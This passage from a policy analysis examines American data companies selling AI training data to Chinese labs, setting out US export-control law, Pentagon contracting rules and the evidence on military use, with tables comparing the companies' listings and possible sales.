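The comparison in dollars exaggerates the difference in what the labs receive. Because exclusive deals carry a premium, a lab that spends all $83 million on off-the-shelf products gets material that would have cost $330 million to $415 million on exclusive terms. At the usual prices for single tasks, $83 million would buy about 40,000 to 400,000 tasks, while DeepSeek used fewer than 25,000 GitHub tasks for V3.2. A lab that spent only a quarter of the money on RL tasks could still add considerably to what it can build itself.

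Price alone does not explain why Chinese labs would buy this data abroad. Huxiu (虎嗅网) relays a report that data showing real users' behavior costs 1,000 to 3,000 yuan an item in China, and that a record of a complex office job done across several programs can cost about 10,000 yuan. The higher price, around $1,500, is well within the American range.

Quality is a more likely reason. The article describes orders worth 5 million yuan that pass through one subcontractor after another until the price per item falls to between 1.5 and 3 yuan. The first 5% of a delivery is carefully labelled, and the rest is padding. Large Chinese buyers have responded with ablation tests, in which they train a model with and without a supplier's data and compare the results. They permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't improve the model. If they test American data in the same way, repeat orders would suggest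 that it helps.

This also casts doubt on the newsletter's claim that Chinese labs cannot get such material anywhere else. According to the same article, investors were valuing some data companies less than a year old at $2 billion to $2.5 billion, betting on much larger orders in 2027. Chinese suppliers exist and have money, but many are not yet reliable.

### McCaul's demand

The first prominent reaction from Congress came on 30 August, when King's article quoted Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. McCaul told the Post that the United States could not spend billions protecting its lead while American companies "package up our best human expertise" for companies tied to the Chinese military. He argued that a company that does business with the US government should not also help a "Pentagon-designated Chinese military company" build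 better AI. None of the four companies responded to the Post.

His words were narrower than the article's summary, which said he told the companies to stop working for China if they wanted government contracts. The designation he mentioned refers to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Under his wording, a data company could keep its federal work and a Chinese customer as long as the customer was not on the list.

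King also wrote that the four companies' data went to the Pentagon as well as to the big American labs. Other accounts describe fewer contracts than this suggests. Surge has listed the US Army and Air Force among its customers. Mercor told its staff in late July, days before the Forbes article appeared, that it had won a federal contract. Forbes described Surge's military contracts as small, according to *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). Neither Guancha nor the newsletter gives a dollar value for any of the contracts or describes government work by AfterQuery or Turing.

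The threat would therefore affect the sellers differently. AfterQuery would give up at least $50 million a year by leaving China and, unless it has unreported federal work, would lose nothing by staying. At Mercor's average margin, $25 million to $40 million in Chinese sales would yield about $8 million to $13 million after direct costs, though off-the-shelf products probably have higher margins. A federal contract of moderate size could be worth more than that, especially if it led to others. Surge would weigh small military contracts against Chinese sales of unknown size.

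Mercor, at least, does not seem to have taken the demand as a reason to leave. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, in The Information, reported that the company was planning to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more customers, including Chinese developers. Its chief executive later rejected accusations of helping others copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*.

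Sean Cai, a data consultant, gave the most developed defense of the trade in an interview with Forbes. He argued that restricting exports would damage American open-source AI, because only the two or three richest labs could afford to build their own networks of experts. His reasoning seems to be that smaller American developers depend on independent data companies, which need many customers to spread the cost of their products. The harm from a restriction would depend on the size of the Chinese market. Losing 2% of revenue would hardly change Mercor's prices, but a company that depends on Chinese customers might have to charge more or close. Others in the industry told Forbes that the trade was shameful.

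### The Chinese response

Chinese commentators answered McCaul within two days. 观察者网 described his demand as forcing companies into an either-or choice and complained in its headline that American politicians could not tolerate even 2% of revenue coming from China. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, made a fuller case on 1 September in a commentary that People's Daily Online also ran as *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026).

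Both relied on the 2%, which is a weak basis for calling the demand excessive. McCaul was worried about how much Mercor's data matters to China, and China's share of Mercor's business doesn't measure that. A small order for a large American company can be an important purchase for a lab with less money. The Global Times also left out AfterQuery's $50 million, and it called professionally labelled data "a core production resource" for AI, one of three essential elements along with computing power and algorithms. Hovde started from the same premise, and it makes the trade harder to dismiss as trivial.

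Its commercial argument was that each country has something to offer, with American companies providing expert-level data and Chinese companies providing cheap basic labelling and material in local languages. The paper warned that if politicians use government contracts as a weapon, foreign investors and partners will wonder which business an American company may have to abandon next. This is a real drawback, although a rule limited to federal contractors and listed military companies would be more predictable than a general ban.

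The Global Times also predicted that restrictions would strengthen China's efforts to become self-reliant. The prediction has some merit, but Chinese data companies were already attracting large investments while American data was freely on sale. A ban would probably speed up a change already under way in the market.

The commentary's claim that China has kept "an open door" to cooperation is harder to accept. By the time the newsletter covered the Forbes report, Chinese regulators had been meeting the country's largest AI companies about restricting foreign access to their best models. Some of the proposals reportedly included limits on training data leaving China. Roko's Basilisk goes too far in treating these limits as settled, since they were still only proposals. But officials in Beijing were at least considering controls on the same kind of product that the Global Times wanted American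 companies to remain free to sell.

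## Whether existing US law can stop the sales, September 2026

Nine days after McCaul's demand, Dagher, who is studying for a law degree and a doctorate at Yale, published a plan on the legal website Lawfare for ending the sales. He thought that almost nothing in force restricted them, but he argued that existing law gave the president the power to end them by writing new rules, without a new act of Congress. The president probably has that power, though less clearly over finished datasets than over custom work. But Dagher overlooked a rule that already applied to Z.ai, one of the two Chinese customers he named.

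### Dagher's plan

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and then restrict dealings with foreigners. President Biden used it in a February 2024 order that is the basis for the Justice Department's rules on bulk personal data, known as the Data Security Program. Dagher wants a second order declaring that the supply of "AI development services" to countries such as China is also an emergency. The Justice Department would then add a new rule to the same program.

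His rule would have a list of data types, from experts' written reasoning to RL environments, and a list of Chinese developers. Selling to a listed developer would be illegal. Before selling to anyone else, a data company would have to find out who really owned the customer and what the customer meant to train, and it would be liable if it ignored obvious signs. The department would update both lists.

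Dagher argues that although data is easy to copy and hard to control, data companies have only a handful of large, well-known customers, who are much easier to check than the millions of people who use a chatbot. The government already restricts sales of other kinds of data. It also pays bounties of 10 to 30%, from a $300 million pool, to people who report breaches of IEEPA rules, and the leading data companies each employ tens of thousands of contractors who might report violations. Some data would still get through, as smuggled chips do, but he thinks it is worth making Chinese labs pay more. Even if the labs could build the same data themselves, they would have to use scarce computing power to do it. Mercor's chief executive has confirmed that the company spends more on tokens, the units in which AI companies sell their models' output, than on its employees.

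The small number of customers is his best argument, though it applies only to the first sale. A buyer outside China could pass a finished file on, and the American seller might never know. The bounties may also do less than he hopes, because a contractor who writes tasks for an off-the-shelf product has little reason to know who buys it. Sales staff would know, but there are far fewer of them.

### Why the personal-data rule misses most sales

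The program's present rule misses most sales of training data because it leaves out data that does not relate to an individual, even if that data is a trade secret or a real person's work. For example, it leaves out a tax return that an accountant completed for a fictional client, because the return contains nothing about anyone's life.

The rule could cover a large set of labelled X-rays from American patients because of the images. It would no longer apply if the seller replaced the images with artificial ones or sold only the radiologists' written reasoning.

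The 2024 order's findings include a warning that bulk personal data can "fuel the creation and refinement of artificial intelligence". The warning is about personal records as raw material for AI, rather than expert-made tasks and demonstrations.

### What the export rules cover

Dagher does not consider applying the Commerce Department's export rules to data, although Hovde had suggested a year earlier that they might already cover some of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules, the Export Administration Regulations, under a 2018 law. They apply to "items", which eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* defines as commodities, software and technology. Software means computer programs. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that technology is "information necessary" for the development or use of something else that the rules cover.

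An RL environment is software in the ordinary sense, since it consists of programs, often including its grader. Demonstrations, comparisons and scoring guides are harder to classify. One could argue that they are technology because a lab uses them to develop a model, which is software. But technology has to be "necessary" for that development, and a lab can usually train its model without any particular collection of legal memos.

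Sellers do not always need a licence to export software or technology. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of items that need one for particular destinations, and most ordinary software can go to China freely. But the law review note *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) points out that American-made items not on the list are still subject to controls on particular users and uses. A coding environment can therefore be legal to send to one Chinese company and illegal to another.

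The export rules do not cover published material. Section 734.7 excludes software that anyone can obtain, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. If a company posts an environment on GitHub for anyone to download, the rules do not stop any Chinese lab from getting it. A product sold to five labs under contracts that forbid them to share it is not published, even though it is off-the-shelf data. But a company could presumably publish an old environment once it had stopped selling, and Chinese labs could then use it without breaking any export rule.

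### The Entity List

BIS listed Z.ai and several of its units in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research, according to the official rule that FR Tracker reproduces. Anyone sending them an item subject to the export rules now needs a licence, even if the item is not on the Commerce Control List, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

So an American company that sends Z.ai an unpublished coding environment needs a licence, and probably won't get one. Dagher's complaint that "the rule is that there is no rule at all" is wrong in this case. He repeats the SemiAnalysis claim that Surge sells training environments to Z.ai, but does not mention Z.ai's listing. If the claim is true, Surge would have committed a violation by delivering software without a licence, but perhaps not by arranging for experts to judge the answers of Z.ai's models.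 No one has published evidence of what Surge delivered or whether it had a licence.

BIS could do the same to other labs without having to define training data. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which companies go on the list. According to Federal Register (2025), the committee adds a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

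The obstacle is mostly political. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the US export blacklist by June 2026, but that the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The blacklist restricts ordinary American products as well as training data, so Beijing would have more reason to retaliate against a listing than against a narrow rule on data.

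The administration was more willing to act in November. It listed six companies connected with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based provider of computing power, and a seventh called Apex Enterprise Solutions. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies Apex as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. BIS acted because advanced chips might reach unauthorized users. But the licence requirement covers all items subject to the export rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). An American company therefore now needs a licence to send Apex a coding environment too. BIS did not list Alibaba itself in this action.

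### Military uses and expert services

Other controls depend on what the customer will do with an item. One restricts exports to military end users in China. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that it may apply to companies trading with anyone on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Being on that list does not automatically make a company a military end user under the export rules, but a seller would be unwise to ignore it. For China, this control has traditionally applied to a set list of items, which is unlikely to include an ordinary coding or office environment.

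The control on military intelligence covers a wider range of items but far fewer customers. A May policy statement (BIS 2025) explains how the control applies to AI training. Most of the statement is about chips, but one paragraph covers an American who "performs any contract, service, or employment" that may assist the training of a model for a company headquartered in China. This is the closest the export rules come to covering custom data. A banker who writes demonstrations for a Chinese lab is assisting its training.

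Under that paragraph, however, the American needs a licence only when there is "knowledge" that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS adds that companies may not deliberately avoid finding out, but a data company selling tasks for a general-purpose assistant will rarely have such knowledge. Tencent's request for cybersecurity data might be a reason to ask more questions, though such data also has defensive uses.

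### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect without public consultation. BIS had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China when it sent one to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. That letter concerned two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released three days earlier.

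The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The government was concerned that a reported way around Fable's safety filters could help attackers. A later letter allowed named organisations to use Mythos, and on 30 June the administration lifted the controls on both models (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

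BIS could use the same procedure against data companies immediately, but it would have to write to each one separately, because a letter to Mercor would not bind AfterQuery. Forbes named four sellers and ChinaTalk later added five, so BIS would need at least nine letters. Another company could then take over the business until it also received a letter.

The legal basis is less certain. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists the two provisions that BIS cited. One allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use. The other, in the 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

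Harvard Law Review published several objections to the letter, and some apply to data better than others. The most serious is that using a model over the internet may not be an export at all, because the user receives only answers, not the model. This objection would not help a company that delivers a finished environment, since the customer gets the whole file. Another is that BIS used a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to restrict foreigners from everywhere. A letter about sales to Chinese labs would fit the rule much better. But BIS also failed to explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and it would have the same difficulty explaining the military-intelligence use of a simulated law office.

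If BIS relied on the provision for emerging technologies, it would have to consider three things that Cremean draws from the 2018 law: how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread. The results for training data are mixed:

- On development abroad, Dagher cites Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. But investors were putting large sums into Chinese data companies by then, so this may change quickly.
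- The effect on American development would be small at Mercor, with 2% of its revenue from Chinese labs, and larger at AfterQuery.
- A control could stop deliveries from known sellers, but labs might turn to distillation or to suppliers in other countries.

Cremean, writing before the Forbes report, thought that many controls on AI software would be ineffective and that any new ones should be narrow. She also argued that courts will generally uphold the government's export decisions. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the Anthropic letter on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later, so the episode shows how fast BIS can act but adds little evidence about how much a court would allow.

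### Finished files and custom work

The export rules apply most clearly to a finished program that crosses a border, and cover services only in special cases. IEEPA can cover services and most other transactions, but the Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials", which protects the free exchange of publications and similar works. In sanctions law, the exemption covers material that already exists, so a new work made to a foreign customer's order has less protection.

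Dagher designs his rule around the exemption. It would apply to "the sale of data as a service, designed with customer specification", but not to open-source environments and datasets available to the general public. Custom work for a Chinese lab fits this description well. The standardised datasets that Forbes reported do not, because the seller makes them before it has a particular customer. They are not available to the general public either, so it is unclear whether his rule would cover them. If it did, the seller could argue that a finished collection of expert writing is informational material, like a textbook. This argument would be weaker for an RL environment, which a lab runs as a program.

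The government could use both laws, with IEEPA for custom work and the Entity List for finished software. This would still not cover finished text datasets unless BIS could show that they count as technology.

Another gap concerns environments that never leave the seller's computers. A Chinese lab's model could connect over the internet to a simulated office in Virginia and practise there. The lab would receive scores and records of what its model did, but not the program. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Rozenshtein notes that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In November, BIS tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips and servers, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block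 China from indirect access to American AI*. Overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies now have to identify their end users. But that rule covers computing power, and a simulated office can run on ordinary computers. If BIS was right in June that access to a model is an export, access to an environment may be one too.

Whether existing law applies may also depend on where an environment is built. An environment built in California still counts as American after the seller copies it to Singapore, so sending it on to Z.ai would require a licence. If local staff in Singapore built it from scratch, the export rules might not apply. The control on services covers "U.S. persons", who include American citizens working abroad but generally not companies incorporated there. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, and several American companies already run labelling operations in China.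 Dagher's article doesn't discuss foreign subsidiaries, and if his rule did not cover them, companies could avoid it by moving the work to them.

Finally, any restriction would have to define the data it covers. A set of worked accounting problems can teach students or train a model, and a copy of a workplace chat program can train a model or test ordinary software. A definition based on content would cover many harmless sales, while one based on purpose would depend on what buyers admitted, and sellers often can't tell how a lab uses an environment.

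A workable definition can be very narrow. BIS, for example, controls one kind of software that trains a neural network to find objects in images of the earth's surface, but not the technology needed to develop that software. The technical description in Berkeley Lab's *Issuance of Export Control Regulations Related to a Type of Artificial Intelligence* even includes how the software matches the "rotational pattern" of objects. Data companies could easily redesign their products to fall outside a definition that precise. It is much easier to name the buyers, as the Entity List does and as Dagher's list of developers would.

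### What the Pentagon may buy

McCaul's demand concerned government contracts, not whether a sale is legal. Section 805 of a defense law for 2024 uses the Chinese military companies list to restrict contracts. Since 30 June 2026 it has barred the Pentagon from making new contracts with a listed company or one it controls. From 30 June 2027 it will also bar the Pentagon from buying goods or services that include those companies' products, with an exception for components and the possibility of a waiver. The section's full text, reproduced in Wifcon's *Prohibition of the Department of Defense Procurement*, contains nothing about American contractors that sell to listed companies.

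Under the text of the law, Mercor could sell to Alibaba and the Pentagon at the same time, though press coverage has sometimes suggested otherwise. Federal News Network's *DoD issues guidance as ban on Chinese companies takes effect* (2026) described the June ban as "barring defense contractors from working directly with companies on the department's blacklist". The 2027 ban might affect a data company that used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to produce tasks for the Pentagon, but only because the company would be supplying something Alibaba had made.

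The companies named in reports about the trade are spread across two lists that barely overlap. One is the Pentagon's, and its current version is in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026).

| Company | Reported connection with American data companies | Chinese military companies list | Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Bought environments from Mercor | Yes, added June 2026 | Singapore subsidiary Apex, November 2026 |
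| Tencent | Sought data; linked to Mercor | Yes | No known listing |
| ByteDance | An executive helped supply the $500 million estimate | No | No known listing |
| Moonshot | Surge customer, in SemiAnalysis's view | No | House committee sought its listing in April 2026 |
| Z.ai | Surge customer, in SemiAnalysis's view | No | Yes, since January 2025 |

A contract rule limited to the Pentagon's list would therefore cover Alibaba and Tencent but not Moonshot or ByteDance. The reasons for the listings are also weak evidence about AI. The Pentagon listed Tencent for an indirect affiliation with China's military, and Alibaba for affiliations with the industry ministry and a state body that supervises government-owned companies. It did not claim in the notice that either company had supplied the military with AI models.

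Congress would have to pass a new provision to turn McCaul's demand into law. It could model the provision on the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on contracting with covered entities that contract with lobbyists*, which bars the Pentagon from hiring an American company that has a contract with a lobbyist for a Chinese military company. That ban also covers the company's parent and subsidiaries, but exempts a company that made reasonable inquiries. The new provision could apply a similar ban to companies that sell training data to listed buyers.

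The Pentagon might instead try to exclude a data company as a "supply chain risk". On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic on this ground under a 2018 procurement law. The court decided that a supplier can be a risk without having bad intentions. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry group CCIA, criticises the ruling as far too broad. But the law covers tampering with or disrupting the systems that the government buys. Selling a separate dataset to Alibaba does neither, so the Pentagon would need a further link between the sale and its own systems.

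### One sale under each rule

Suppose an American company sells Alibaba 500 finished coding tasks for $500,000. Each task has a faulty program, a written instruction and a set of hidden tests. The programs are already public on GitHub, but the instructions and tests are the company's own and only paying customers can get them. The package is therefore American software subject to the export rules. The company would not expect the package to be on the Commerce Control List unless some task has unusual content, such as controlled encryption.

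Next the company checks the customer. Alibaba is on the Chinese military companies list, but that does not forbid the sale. If the contract is with Apex, the company needs a licence because of the Entity List. If the contract is with Alibaba's main business in China, the company still has to consider military uses. It has no sign that the tasks are meant for military intelligence, and BIS has not sent it a letter, so it can deliver them without a licence. The Justice Department's rule does not apply because the tasks contain no personal data. The company can also keep any Pentagon contracts it has.

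Changing the buyer or the product can change the answer:

| Sale | Licence needed under current rules? |
|---|---|
| Finished coding tasks delivered to Alibaba in China | Probably not |
| The same tasks delivered to Apex or Z.ai | Yes, and BIS would probably refuse |
| The same tasks, after the company has published them for free | No |
| Z.ai's model practises on the company's own servers | Unsettled; traditionally not |
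| American experts compare the answers of Z.ai's models | Unclear; the results might count as technology |

If Alibaba later passed the tasks to Z.ai, that would also need a licence, because the export rules cover transfers within a foreign country. The American company could forbid such a transfer in its contract, but it would probably find out about one only if someone at one of the two labs told it.

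## The October 2026 report and its argument

New restrictions would be justified only if the sales do serious harm, and the report that Christensen covered on Townhall in October warned that they do. The report's title, publisher, authors, funding and evidence are unconfirmed. Townhall tagged the article "CASE report", presumably from the publisher's initials, and "federal contractors", which suggests some connection with McCaul's demand about government contracts. The tags are not enough to identify the publisher or attribute a recommendation to the report.

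The report's date limits what it could have taken from the press. By 26 October, Forbes had published its investigation and SemiAnalysis its brief claim about Surge. ChinaTalk did not link Mercor's coding environments to Alibaba until 11 November, and the House committees did not publish their findings on Chinese models until later that month. Unless the report drew on its own investigation of the trade, it had little evidence of what any particular Chinese lab had bought.

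### Four steps from a sale to a threat

The warning has two parts, one about national security and one about technological leadership. The security part justifies stopping the sales only if four things are true:

1. The data makes Chinese models better.
2. Those models serve the Chinese military.
3. The labs would not have made the same gains without American data.
4. Stopping the sales would cost America less than it saves.

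The leadership part of the argument does not depend on military use, since a better Chinese model can take customers from OpenAI without it. But governments usually want a stronger reason than commercial competition to forbid a sale, which is probably why critics of the trade mention the military so often.

The coverage gives the report's conclusion but not its reasoning, so it is unclear which steps the report argues for and which it assumes. Dagher gives the fullest public version of the case. He argues for the first step by citing the SemiAnalysis claim and the prices labs pay, and for the third by citing the weakness of China's own data industry. He assumes the second. He treats the sales as a national security matter throughout but gives no example of the Chinese military using a model. On the fourth, he argues that a restriction would raise Beijing's costs even if some data got through,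 but he does not estimate what American companies would lose.

McCaul, by contrast, mainly emphasized the second step in his remarks to King, and the only military tie he named was the Pentagon's list.

If a step in the argument is only partly true, the harm is smaller. Suppose that American data brings a Chinese lab's next model forward by three months. If the lab could make up two of those months with Chinese suppliers and distillation, stopping the sales would delay the model by one month. The Chinese military would then go without a somewhat better model for a month, and only in work where it uses that lab's models.

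### What Chinese military contracts show

The largest public study of who sells AI to China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), appeared in September 2025, before the dispute over training data began. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 award notices for AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The researchers wanted to know how far China had succeeded in drawing civilian companies and universities into military work, a policy called military-civil fusion.

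The researchers found the notices with keyword searches and used language models to sort them and extract the bidders, winners and prices, checking a sample by hand. They found that 1,560 organisations had won at least one contract, and concentrated on those that had won at least two. After crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies, they had 338 suppliers, and they looked up each one's website and business registration. They divided the suppliers into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which they defined as companies that do not report state ownership.

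Nontraditional vendors made up nearly three-quarters of the 338, or about 250 companies. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. CSET, the Georgetown University research center that published the study, concluded that such companies appear to play a substantial role in supplying the PLA with AI.

Nontraditional vendors made up three-quarters of the 338 suppliers but won a smaller share of the contracts. If the 1,222 organisations outside that group won one contract each, the 338 won about 1,635 in total. The nontraditional vendors won 764 of these, a little under half, or about three per company. The biggest winners were still mostly traditional suppliers, with state-owned companies and defense-linked research institutions taking 11 of the top 15 places.

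Not every nontraditional vendor is outside the state defense sector. The researchers relied on what companies report about themselves, and thought many of these vendors almost certainly had indirect or hidden ties to the state. The study also leaves out classified contracts and a set of notices from early 2023, so it understates how much AI the PLA buys.

### What the contracts can show about the labs

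The study does support one part of the second step, that a Chinese technology company's private ownership is no reason to assume it stays out of military work. Many more companies want such work than get it, since 3,789 organisations bid for at least one of the contracts and fewer than half of them won any. McFaul and colleagues add that a public contract can lead to others that the PLA awards by invitation and does not announce.

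But the study examined the PLA's suppliers, while the dispute over training data is about a few particular labs. Even if most of those suppliers are private, they may be a minority of all private companies. The three-quarters figure therefore can't be used to estimate how likely it is that Moonshot or ByteDance works for the PLA. To show that either does, one would need a PLA contract with the lab or its subsidiary, or evidence that the military uses its models.

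The study also defines AI broadly, counting autonomous vehicles, virtual reality, logistics systems and robotics as well as language models. A company that sold the PLA two drones could count as a supplier without having trained a language model. The notices end in December 2024, before the release of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, the two models that SemiAnalysis linked to American environments.

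The contracts are also small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, which is slightly less than American data companies charge for one faithful copy of Slack. The six Chinese companies in the estimate of AI revenue earn about $11 billion a year, so the published contracts would be a minor source of income even if those companies won them all. Demand is rising, though. The number of notices grew from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20% (the study gives 16%).

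A supplier that depends on contracts of this size could hardly train a competitive language model from scratch. It would more likely take an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and adapt it to the PLA's needs. The award notice would then name the supplier but might not name the lab that trained the model. McFaul and colleagues planned a separate study of the PLA's requests for bids, which describe the technology it wants in more detail and so might reveal more about this use of open-weight models.

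### Models that anyone can download

Open weights change what the second step requires. The PLA can use a Kimi model without a contract with Moonshot, and without Moonshot's approval or knowledge. If American data improves an open-weight model, the Chinese military can use the improved model as soon as the lab publishes it, as can everyone else, including the American military.

This makes the second step easier to believe, but it also means that McCaul's rule, which is based on a lab's military ties, would miss labs that have none but whose models the PLA can still use. Moonshot is not on the Pentagon's list, so a data company could sell to it freely under his rule, and the PLA could download the resulting model. CSET also reported that the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions were not under US sanctions.

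The PLA may not depend on Chinese models. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*, published on 5 August 2026, describes it as using distillation to draw on American models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If that is right, the military has a use for what the best language models can do and another way to get it, so cutting off data sales would achieve less. However, this route is less secure for the PLA, because OpenAI can close an account when it discovers who is behind it, whereas a lab cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

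The evidence is more direct for one of the labs, Zhipu (now Z.ai). A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China has an annex on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force.

The military benefit should also depend on what the data teaches. A model that has practised in simulated offices may become better at working through long files and keeping track of a task, which would help a military planner as well as an accountant. This benefit is real but diffuse, and nobody has measured it. Cybersecurity data would have a much clearer military use, but no one has shown that an American company supplied any to a Chinese lab. Ordinary programming tasks fall in between. According to EconoTimes, ChinaTalk cautioned that coding work alone does not necessarily give a model cyber capabilities.

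### The revenue America would lose

On the fourth step, the usual argument against restriction is that American companies would lose money and Chinese ones would gain it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Chinese industry, makes this argument in general terms in *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (2026). ITIF supports moving American companies' production out of China but opposes cutting off most sales there, arguing that the customers would buy from Chinese companies or from companies in allied countries instead.

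The argument is strongest for products that cost a lot to develop and little to copy, such as off-the-shelf environments. If an environment costs $300,000 to build and has three American buyers, the seller has to charge each of them $100,000 to break even. Two more buyers in China would lower that price to $60,000. The American labs might then pay less, or the seller might keep the difference and spend some of it on the next environment.

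ITIF's argument, however, was not about training data and fits most other goods better. A Chinese airline that buys an American aircraft does not use it to build a competing aircraft, whereas a Chinese lab buys training data to build a model that competes with those of the data company's American customers. The data company's income from China therefore has to be weighed against what OpenAI, Anthropic and others may lose.

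Even the highest estimate of that income, the $500 million that Chinese labs reportedly spend each year, is only about 0.5% of the estimated $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. If American data helped Chinese labs take that share of the two companies' business, the companies would lose as much as the data sales bring in. Whether the data helps Chinese labs that much depends on the first and third steps.

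The sellers would also bear only part of the loss. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. If that were typical, contractors would receive about $330 million of the $500 million, and the companies would keep about $170 million. Some contractors live outside the United States, and many of the specialists could probably find other projects while demand from American labs keeps growing. A few companies, such as AfterQuery, could still be severely hurt, and Mercor's current 2% understates what it hopes to earn from the Asian expansion that Osawa described.

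Scale's refusal to sell to Chinese labs shows that a large data company can operate without these sales, though Fenkell did not say how much revenue the policy has cost. Scale would also gain from a ban, because its competitors would lose customers that Scale does not serve.

The long-term effect on competition is harder to judge. Hovde's worry about foreign data companies taking over the world market is relevant because a ban would send Chinese labs' orders to Chinese suppliers, which could use the money and practice to improve. In a few years, those suppliers might compete with Mercor and Surge in other countries. A ban could then cost well over $500 million a year, although the losses would come late and no one can say how much of them would have happened anyway.

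### Other costs of a restriction

American companies that use Chinese models might also lose out if those models improve more slowly. The House Homeland Security Committee found that businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American ones. If American data makes those models better, American users get some of the benefit at little or no charge. The committee regards this dependence as a danger, so it would hardly count slower progress as a loss, though a startup that has built its product on a Chinese model would.

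Checking customers would also cost money. Under Dagher's proposal, data companies would have to investigate even their American buyers. The small startups that build environments would need legal advice that a company like Mercor can easily afford. These startups have few customers, though, so the work would be limited. The difficult cases would be resellers and foreign buyers with complicated ownership.

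Roko's Basilisk raises a different objection, that the government would have to decide what professional expertise a citizen may sell abroad. US export rules already restrict what Americans may do for foreign weapons programs and military intelligence, whatever their profession, so the newsletter exaggerates when it says no democracy has drawn such a line. Extending these limits to a lawyer who grades legal memos or an accountant who completes practice tax returns would still be a large step. Such people sell similar knowledge to Chinese companies every day as advisers, and it would be odd to let an accountant prepare a company's real tax return but not a practice one.

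A ban would also end a source of information about Chinese AI, because suppliers learn about a lab's plans from its orders. For example, American salespeople learned something from Tencent's request that the company might not have announced. Suppliers would learn more from a custom order than from the purchase of a finished product.

This information may be worth little to the United States at present, because it is held by the data companies, which do not disclose their customers and have no general duty to tell the government what those customers ask for. Chinese labs can also learn from the trade. Fenkell warned that training data shows where American AI capabilities are headed, and a Chinese lab that looks through an American company's catalogue can see which skills other customers have been paying to develop. A licence requirement would give the government more information than either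 free trade or a complete ban, since officials would learn from each application what a Chinese lab wanted to buy. But if officials refused nearly all applications, the labs would soon stop applying.

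## How much the purchased data adds to Chinese models

A restriction is worthwhile only if American data makes Chinese models noticeably better and Chinese labs could not soon replace it. No one has published a comparison of a Chinese model trained with and without an American company's data. The nearest evidence is in the labs' technical reports on how they trained their models. The labs describe the tasks they built in some detail but disclose little about what they bought.

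### Tasks the labs built themselves

DeepSeek gives the most precise figures. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists the tasks on which the company trained its model to work as an agent, using tools over many steps to reach a goal.

| Kind of task | Number | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Models wrote the questions from web material |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Reported problems and fixes on GitHub |
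| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Problems taken from the internet |
| General tool use | 4,417 | Models wrote the tasks and built the environments |

DeepSeek describes 85,267 agent tasks in total, and its account suggests that few were purchased. But it does not say who wrote the demonstrations or human judgments it used elsewhere in post-training, and it added some search examples from older datasets without giving their source.

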